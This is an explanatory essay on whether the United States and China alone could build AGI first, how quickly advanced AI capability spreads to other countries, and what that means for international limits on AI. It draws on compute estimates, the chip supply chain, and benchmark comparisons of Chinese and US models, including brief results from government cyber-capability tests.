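# Would a few leading powers build AGI first, and what does the spread of advanced technology mean for limits on AI?

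## What is the claim, and why does restraint depend on it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and some researchers and officials want governments to slow, cap or halt the attempt. Any of these measures is called restraint, whether one state acts alone or several agree. Proposals for restraint depend on who could build AGI. A common claim is that only a few powers, chiefly the United States and China, could build it first, and that everyone else would follow later. If that is right, only a few governments need to agree to hold back, and they can use the others' lag to estimate roughly how long they have before other countries matter. If it is wrong, an agreement among the leaders could achieve very little, or could do harm.

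### The terms

People define AGI differently, and the expected date depends heavily on the definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to work. The definition therefore affects any claim about who will be first, because a stricter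 one puts AGI further off and leaves more time for the ranking of countries to change.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and summarising, rather than one job. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a developer can improve its systems quickly and still fall behind. But a follower that matches last year's best system has all of that system's capabilities. If those capabilities were dangerous when the leader first had them, they are still dangerous after ten developers have them.

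Developers make these systems in training runs, in which a computer program adjusts a model's billions of numerical settings (its parameters, or weights) as it works through examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, which uses the most computing, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer also needs electricity to run the chips throughout, vast amounts of text, images and other data, and skilled people, especially for the later stages, which use less computing but much more labour. The computing capacity used to train, test and run AI is called compute. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI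 Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the same report's estimate that the largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, so a state that obtains a model without training it still needs chips to get the best out of it.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, whether by copying, purchase, theft or independent work. Lag is the time between when a capability first appears and when it appears in a follower's systems. Each lag is specific to a capability and a follower, so China's lag behind the United States differs from Brazil's, and both can change from year to year.

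### Three claims that travel together

People who say that a few leading powers would build AGI first are often making claims about three things: which state's territory or companies would produce the first AGI, how soon others could build it too, and whose consent a limit would need to work. Each claim needs different evidence. Counting today's chips and money helps a good deal in predicting who would be first, but less in predicting how soon others would follow. The necessary signatories include everyone who could break the limit and anyone whose help the parties need to enforce it, such as a country that makes a rare component but has no significant AI developer.

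Even if only a few countries could build the first AGI, others may catch up too soon for the delay to matter to a treaty. Suppose that only countries A and B own enough chips to train the first AGI, and that a company in A does so in January. The company publishes part of its method, sells access to the model, and loses a copy of the weights to a thief. By September, laboratories in C, D and E run systems just as good.

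If A and B instead sign a pact the month before and train nothing, C, D and E have no new paper to read and no weights to steal. But chips get cheaper and methods improve, and two years later they can do the training themselves. So the pact works for only two years unless C, D and E sign it too.

The delay changed between the two versions because C, D and E could copy a working system in eight months but would need two years without one to copy. Distillation, an existing technique in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", illustrates the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a teacher, though it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose owners keep the weights private.

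### The argument for restraint among a few

With the claims apart, the case for a limit among the leaders has four steps.

1. Few can build it. The chips, money and skilled people that a frontier training run needs sit in a small number of states, chiefly the United States and China.
2. So few must agree. A limit that binds those states binds everyone who could build AGI soon.
3. Followers are late. States outside the agreement lack the inputs and need years to gather them.
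4. So there is time. While the delay lasts, the limit holds without the followers, and its parties can spend the interval on safety research or on bringing others in.

The odd-numbered steps are checkable statements of fact, but the even-numbered ones are inferences, and each needs a further assumption. Inferring few signatories from few builders assumes that the states able to build AGI first are also the only ones able to build it while the front-runners hold back. Inferring available time from late followers assumes that we can estimate the delay after the leaders stop from the delay observed while they are racing. The delay might be longer after they stop, since there would be less to copy, or shorter, if talent and capital moved to wherever the work was still legal.

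*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats the race as mainly one between the United States and China. Two of its contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in place of a universal treaty. The cartel would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, but would not stop anyone from building AGI. This is a more modest aim than a halt, but it also assumes that a handful of parties can set terms for the rest.

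The premise that few can build AGI does not favour restraint on its own. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* also describes a contest among great powers, in which China is not "out of the game yet", but concludes from this that the free world must keep its lead. Someone who accepts the premise still has to decide whether to bargain with the other leading power or try to stay ahead of it.

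### The argument that a limit leaks

The opposing case starts from diffusion.

1. Knowledge spreads. Researchers publish, change employers and copy one another, and some companies release their models for anyone to download.
2. Chips spread as well, and better methods get more capability out of each one.
3. So the number of actors able to build a given system grows, and weaker ones join as time passes.
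4. A limit among the leaders therefore ends in one of two ways. Either the followers carry on and take the lead, or they reach the forbidden level and the limit expires.

All of this is consistent with the United States or China being first in an open race. The dispute is over what happens afterward and who has to sign. In step 4, the limit expires once followers reach the level at which the leaders stopped, but to take the lead, followers have to go past that level without an example to follow.

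The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains support for both arguments. It puts the cost of building a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that few developers could do it. It also observes that distillation, together with methods for spreading one training job over many separate computers or data centres, has made many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities, and that this increasingly lets less well-resourced actors develop and deploy powerful systems. These points can both be true, because the high cost applies to building a leading system from scratch, while the cheaper routes mostly help those who come afterwards.

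A separate worry is how far beyond states the technology might spread. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence between states. He sees the main danger in individuals and small groups gaining the means to make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, the success of a limit could eventually depend on these people, who don't sign treaties, as well as on states.

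### Where the arguments came from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked whether the leading project could get far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one sufficient for complete world domination. His chapter was not mainly about limits on AI, but he had to consider how far followers lag behind the leader to answer this question. He wrote that imitation works against the leader and helps those behind, though a follower who drops too far back may lose this help, as a racing cyclist loses the shelter of the riders in front. He took lags of "a few months to a few years" to be typical, based on a short table of past technology races.

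Bostrom thinks that whether a lag of that size matters depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. In his example, a project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability). It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, then three more months to finish. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month twelve, while the follower reaches the self-improvement point only in month fifteen. The small head start is decisive because the last stretch is so much faster than the rest.

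That example depends on a sudden acceleration, and critics challenged this assumption at once. When KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, presented the chapter to an online reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019) later set out the gradualist view in full in order to argue against it. On that view, progress is continuous, many projects share in it through trade and theft, rivals are always only slightly behind, and coalitions form against whoever is in front. Anyone who accepts this view will expect short lags between projects and will think that an agreement to limit AI needs many signatories.

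In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, devoted its annual strategy workshop on AGI to coordination among great powers. The resulting white paper, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), takes China and the United States as "test cases". It also cites a 2017 survey that found 45 projects trying to build AGI, just over half of them in the United States and only a few in China or Russia. This resembles the small-numbers argument, but the paper's comparison of AGI with nuclear weapons and space flight points more towards spread. Nuclear weapons are so expensive to build that only governments can realistically do it, whereas the paper describes the cost of AGI as unknown but potentially very high, AI development as getting cheaper, and the field as "increasingly democratized". Satellites can see enrichment plants and rocket sites, but the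 workshop participants doubted that anyone could reliably monitor every developer of AGI. If small-scale actors could acquire the necessary resources, the incentive to join a coalition would weaken, though the participants thought this unlikely but not impossible.

Some of this is out of date. Duettmann and colleagues wrote that shared models and distributed computing were removing the need for expensive server farms, but frontier training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Their claim may still describe developers behind the frontier better than those at it.

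Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, makes the bluntest version of the argument from spread. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In the fourth, he argues that people can't simply decide not to build it, because graphics chips "are everywhere" and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer can build something able to destroy the world, he expects "5 other actors" to be able to do the same. If all the powerful actors refrain, he writes, that "just delays this time limit", unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

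The post doesn't derive the two years or the five actors, and elsewhere it gives the gap as six months, a year, or "six months or three years", so it is probably best to read these figures as an order of magnitude. Yudkowsky concedes in the passage that there is a leading actor, that the others arrive later, and that joint restraint buys time. But he denies that this time is unlimited, and since he thinks that making AGI safe is extremely hard, any deadline is bad news for him. In the comments under his *AGI Ruin*, a reader from his own circle who posts as evhub dismissed the item as an answer to "a particular bad plan", and another commenter found that too dismissive of an important point.

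## Who is able to build frontier AI today?

The argument for a limit among a few states starts with the inputs to a training run. Chips are the easiest of these to count because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, few companies make them, and those companies report their sales to investors. Ownership and production are both concentrated, but in different countries and companies. Most AI chips are in the United States and belong to a few US companies, while several of the hardest steps in making them are done in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

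### Countries

The most direct estimate of national shares of AI compute comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports by Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group. According to its October 2026 figures, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% is in the rest of the world.

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory in one unit, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. To make the estimate, researchers can therefore follow most of the world's supply through customs records and then add what China produces at home.

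The US share of new computing power is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the yearly figures, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power sold up to then, so a country that bought heavily in 2022 and little afterwards would now have a very small share of the total.

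To add up chips of different strengths, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* counts a million Google chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power by this measure, because many of its chips are weaker models.

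Counting sites gives a very different picture, with the United States, China and the European Union about level. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a census of large public cloud providers by University of Oxford researchers, who found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, including 26 clusters in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Of the 33 countries, 24 had hardware suitable for training AI models. But a modest cluster counts as much as an enormous one in this census, so it is better evidence about who can train some AI model than about who can train a frontier one.

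### Location, ownership and use

A chip in a Malaysian data centre might belong to a Singaporean company that rents it to a Chinese developer. The chip would count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Malaysia could close the data centre and the owner could end the lease, but the Chinese developer is the one that gets a model out of the chip.

The customs estimate counts by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The two estimates cover different periods, but smuggling probably explains much of the difference, since the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. The ownership count puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million for the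 world and 1 million for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is another 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would raise China's share to about 8%.

Neither estimate counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, does, and puts China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That total includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million rented through foreign clouds. The same study gives the United States a roughly 16-fold advantage, but in compute for training AI rather than in total chips. A 16-fold advantage in total chips would require the United States to have about 74 million, while a world stock of 20 million growing 2.5-fold would have reached only 50 million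 by the end of 2026.

| Count | What it measures | United States | China | Smuggled chips | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs | Location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Hard to trace | Go to the host country |
| Epoch AI, owners | Ownership, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five firms only) | Just over 5% | Excludes them | Go to the cloud company |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | Compute available to China, 2026 | 16 times China's, for training | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | Includes them | Go to China |

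The Chinese figures are the least reliable in these counts. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, used Epoch's data on computing clusters and labelled the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is limited. Estimates can also change a lot when researchers revise their methods. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put them at about a fifth. But even if China's true share were twice the customs estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much compute as China.

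### Companies and their governments

Companies train the frontier models and own most of the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The total for all US companies is higher, because these five don't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Some of the leading developers own very little computing hardware. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rents mostly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership, counting research, training and running models for customers. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind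 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain. Epoch also says its median estimate for smuggled chips was about a third of China's whole stock, which implies a stock of around 2 million at that date. OpenAI alone was using nearly as much as dozens of Chinese developers had to share.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large US companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

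A government that agreed to restraint would have to make such companies comply. Export law is one way the United States can do this, and in 2026 the government used it on an AI model for the first known time. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that in June the government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic considered the security problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification, but it complied and switched the models off for every customer.

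Hardware licensing is an older instrument, and the US and Chinese governments have both used it at the same time. From January 2026, US companies could apply to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to the Institute for Progress, applicants had to certify that the sales would not leave US customers short. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated that three million H200s in one year would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. When Tom's Hardware reported on the stalemate, Nvidia had licences and orders but had not delivered any H200s.

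In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended licensing to rented computing. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100 chips. ChinaTalk considers the rule a landmark but doubts that the department will enforce it.

Governments can also act on the sites themselves. A host state could, for example, send inspectors. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and nobody can draw that much power without the local utility and authorities knowing. Even outsiders can follow construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, dates the opening of each building from satellite photographs of cooling fans and parked cars, and takes a later completion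 date from a local government notice.

The Chinese state also has influence, mainly because it supplies money and computing. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups and a national network intended to pool computing from public and private data centres. It also finds that private companies produce most of the growth, and that the state has allocated chips to them wastefully.

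These measures show that both governments can quickly stop a sale or a service. But an agreement to halt or cap frontier AI would have to limit what US companies may train in the US, and none of the US measures did that.

### The supply chain

Making an AI chip takes several stages of production. Some are supply bottlenecks, controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny the product to others.

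The chip supply chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the advanced machines (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). US controls restrict their sale to China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have comparable machines of its own until after 2030.

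Factories then use the machines to make processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces most of the advanced AI chips. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to print fine patterns with less advanced equipment, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited yields (the fraction of chips that work) below 50% for SMIC and about 90% for TSMC on the same process generation. TSMC also uses newer processes that fit about twice as many transistors into the same area.

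Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. The main suppliers of advanced memory are in South Korea and the United States, according to Rogers in *US export controls boost innovation in China*. As newer AI chips carry more memory, its share of the cost of a chip's components has risen from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together, so it dominates two of the three components that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer* treats as critical.

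American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale and leave the manufacturing to others, while Google and Amazon design chips of their own. Nvidia also has an advantage in software. CUDA, its system for programming the chips, has been refined for many more years than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers often describe as unstable.

Neither the United States nor China controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. The United States leads in design and has part of the memory industry, but its companies depend on processors made in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines. In China, Huawei designs chips, SMIC fabricates them and CXMT makes memory, but all three trail the foreign leaders, and the country lacks the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

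The United States offsets some of its dependence through export laws that can apply to foreign suppliers. The November rule also closed a route that let chip factories clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and the South Korean company Samsung soon began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to reporting that ChinaTalk cites. This power depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms continuing to follow US rules, so an agreement that relied on denying chips to others would need their countries' help.

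### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

The bottlenecks show up in the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output for the year is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total (or 6% at the top of Epoch's range).

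For 2028, the same report estimates Huawei's output at about 1 million and Nvidia's at nearly 100 million, so Huawei would make roughly 1% as much as Nvidia if it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The percentage falls mainly because Nvidia's output grows about fourfold, but also because Huawei's supply of foreign memory runs out. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

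A forecast like this could be too pessimistic about China. Other Chinese companies also design chips, and ServerNews reports that Huawei has moved up its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI, by nine months to early 2027. Smuggling could also give Huawei more memory. But even if it smuggled ten times as much as Chinese factories supply in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, Epoch estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The forecast could also be too optimistic about China, because all these figures use rated speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

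The Horinger data centre has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Larger Chinese sites are planned. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, though TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to use them to run models and has no current plans to train on them.

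### Who could be first if AGI came soon

If AGI came by 2028 or 2029, developers would have to build it mostly with chips and sites that already exist or are under construction. At Horinger, a building has taken about two years to go from the start of its shell to full operation, and a chip industry takes much longer to catch up. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the US and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models in Epoch's database. On these figures, a US company would be the most likely builder and a Chinese one the only serious rival.

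China's smaller stock of chips doesn't rule it out as a builder of frontier AI, because a training run needs only part of a country's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China was still producing competitive models despite export controls because the controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole ecosystem. At its rated speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. The largest training runs probably passed that size in 2025. Real runs are much slower, but even at a fifth of the rated speed, 10^26 operations would take only five weeks. The harder problem may be getting Huawei's chips to work together for that long. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, it couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

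The final training run is also only part of the compute the first developer needs. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that already knows the method can skip many of the failed experiments, so it needs less compute than the first developer did.

Beijing could try to offset the gap by concentrating its chips. Half of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to China would be more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But these chips are of different types and spread across many locations, some of them abroad under US licensing rules, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. It is also unclear whether Beijing wants to concentrate its chips. Brookings, a US think tank, argues that the United States would have the decisive advantage in a race to AGI determined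 by compute, but that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and adoption of AI across the economy.

The later AGI comes, the less useful today's shares of AI computing power are for predicting who will build it. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the United States to stay ahead if the decisive advances come in the next few years, because chips limit progress more than electricity, where China is strong. It concedes that China would be in a strong position in the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2028, but about equal to the world's total stock at the end of 2025. The gap in models is already much smaller than the gap in chips. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American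 ones by seven months on average.

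## How far behind the leader are the followers?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months. Researchers measure this delay by taking the follower's best model and finding when the leader first had one as good. They can also compare the scores of both sides' best models on the same day. Newspapers call both measures "the gap", but the difference in score isn't a reliable guide to the length of the delay.

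### Time and score

Either comparison needs a common scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything a general-purpose model does, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them. As the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the single capability score that best predicts all its results. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

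In May 2024 DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4, 14 months after its release. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's model was only about three points behind the best American one, because American models had improved little since GPT-4. In December 2025 the best Chinese model was nearly nine points behind, although American developers had passed its level only eight months earlier. The gap in ability had grown even though the time lag had shrunk, because the leaders were improving much faster.

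A gap in time can also be measured backward, as the months since the leader was at the follower's present level, or forward, as the months until the follower reaches the leader's present level, which requires a forecast. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimates a backward-looking gap of about five months. By extending the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 also expects them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The forward-looking gap is closer to what a treaty's drafters would want to know, but nearly all published measurements are backward-looking.

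### Chinese models and open-weight models

Every model that led the index between the start of 2023 and December 2025 was American. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the leading US model scored no more than one point higher. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. By the end of the period, no Chinese model had outscored o3, which OpenAI had released in April that year.

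Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops at once. A single reading therefore depends a good deal on who released a model most recently, so the average is more informative.

Epoch AI has also measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this lag overlaps with China's but is not identical to it. In 2024, for example, the American company Meta briefly closed the open-weight gap when its Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model. Partly for this reason, the open-weight lag averaged only roughly 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

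For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leader by four months on average, with a score gap of eight points. The four-month figure is based on a generous rule that an open model has caught up unless the earlier leader was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error on both scores are several points wide, so the generous rule can treat the two models as equals and start counting the lag from a later date. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6's gap with the leader rose from six points to almost eight, while its lag under the strict rule grew by three days.

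### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran the most detailed public test of a Chinese model so far. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. One was a set of abstract puzzles, and the other required models to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

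| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
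| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

To combine these results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for marking exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

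The function σ converts the difference between a model's capability θ and a task's difficulty δ into the model's probability of success, p, which is one half when θ equals δ. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, δ cancels, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, each give or take 28. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 times, as high. (CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which would make it 14 times, so the tripling is probably a rounded figure.)

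A 12.5-fold difference in the odds of success affects some scores much more than others. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, but if DeepSeek's model already succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should only rise to 99.6%. On a benchmark made up mostly of tasks that both models nearly always solve, their scores will therefore be within a few points of each other, however much the models differ on harder work.

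The factor of 12.5 is also an average over very different subjects. Odds that much higher should have put GPT-5.5 clearly ahead on PUMaC, a set of high-school competition problems, but it tied with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek has nearly caught up in this sort of mathematics but is far behind in cyber work and abstract reasoning.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, because it performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's technical report implied a lag of about two months, since it showed the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, however, gave Opus 4.6 a score of 999, about 200 points above DeepSeek's model. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to a set before it had results, and the model did worst on tests that DeepSeek had left out.

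The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that some of its tests were private. Outsiders can't rerun private tests, which is a weakness when the evaluator belongs to one of the two competing governments. But keeping tests private also stops developers from preparing their models for the questions. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Even on CTF-Archive, a public benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, estimates a similar lag using a different method.

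The Decoder also disputes the trend. CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling away, but an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap. The estimate that the lag was roughly eight months in spring 2026 is better supported than the claim that it was growing.

CAISI's other tests show the same uneven pattern. CAISI (2025) found in November that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93% to 92%) but was well behind on CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark (about 50% to 66%). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens that Chinese model, released in June 2026, to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The fall in the lag from eight months to six may be real progress, but it may also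 reflect a change of tests, because the July results leave out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

### Cyber tasks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

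A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models exploited an average of 20 of them to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The results are preliminary, and the institutes based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on the browser test alone. The simulated network also had no defenders, so completing the attack shows only that a model can break into a small, weakly protected company.

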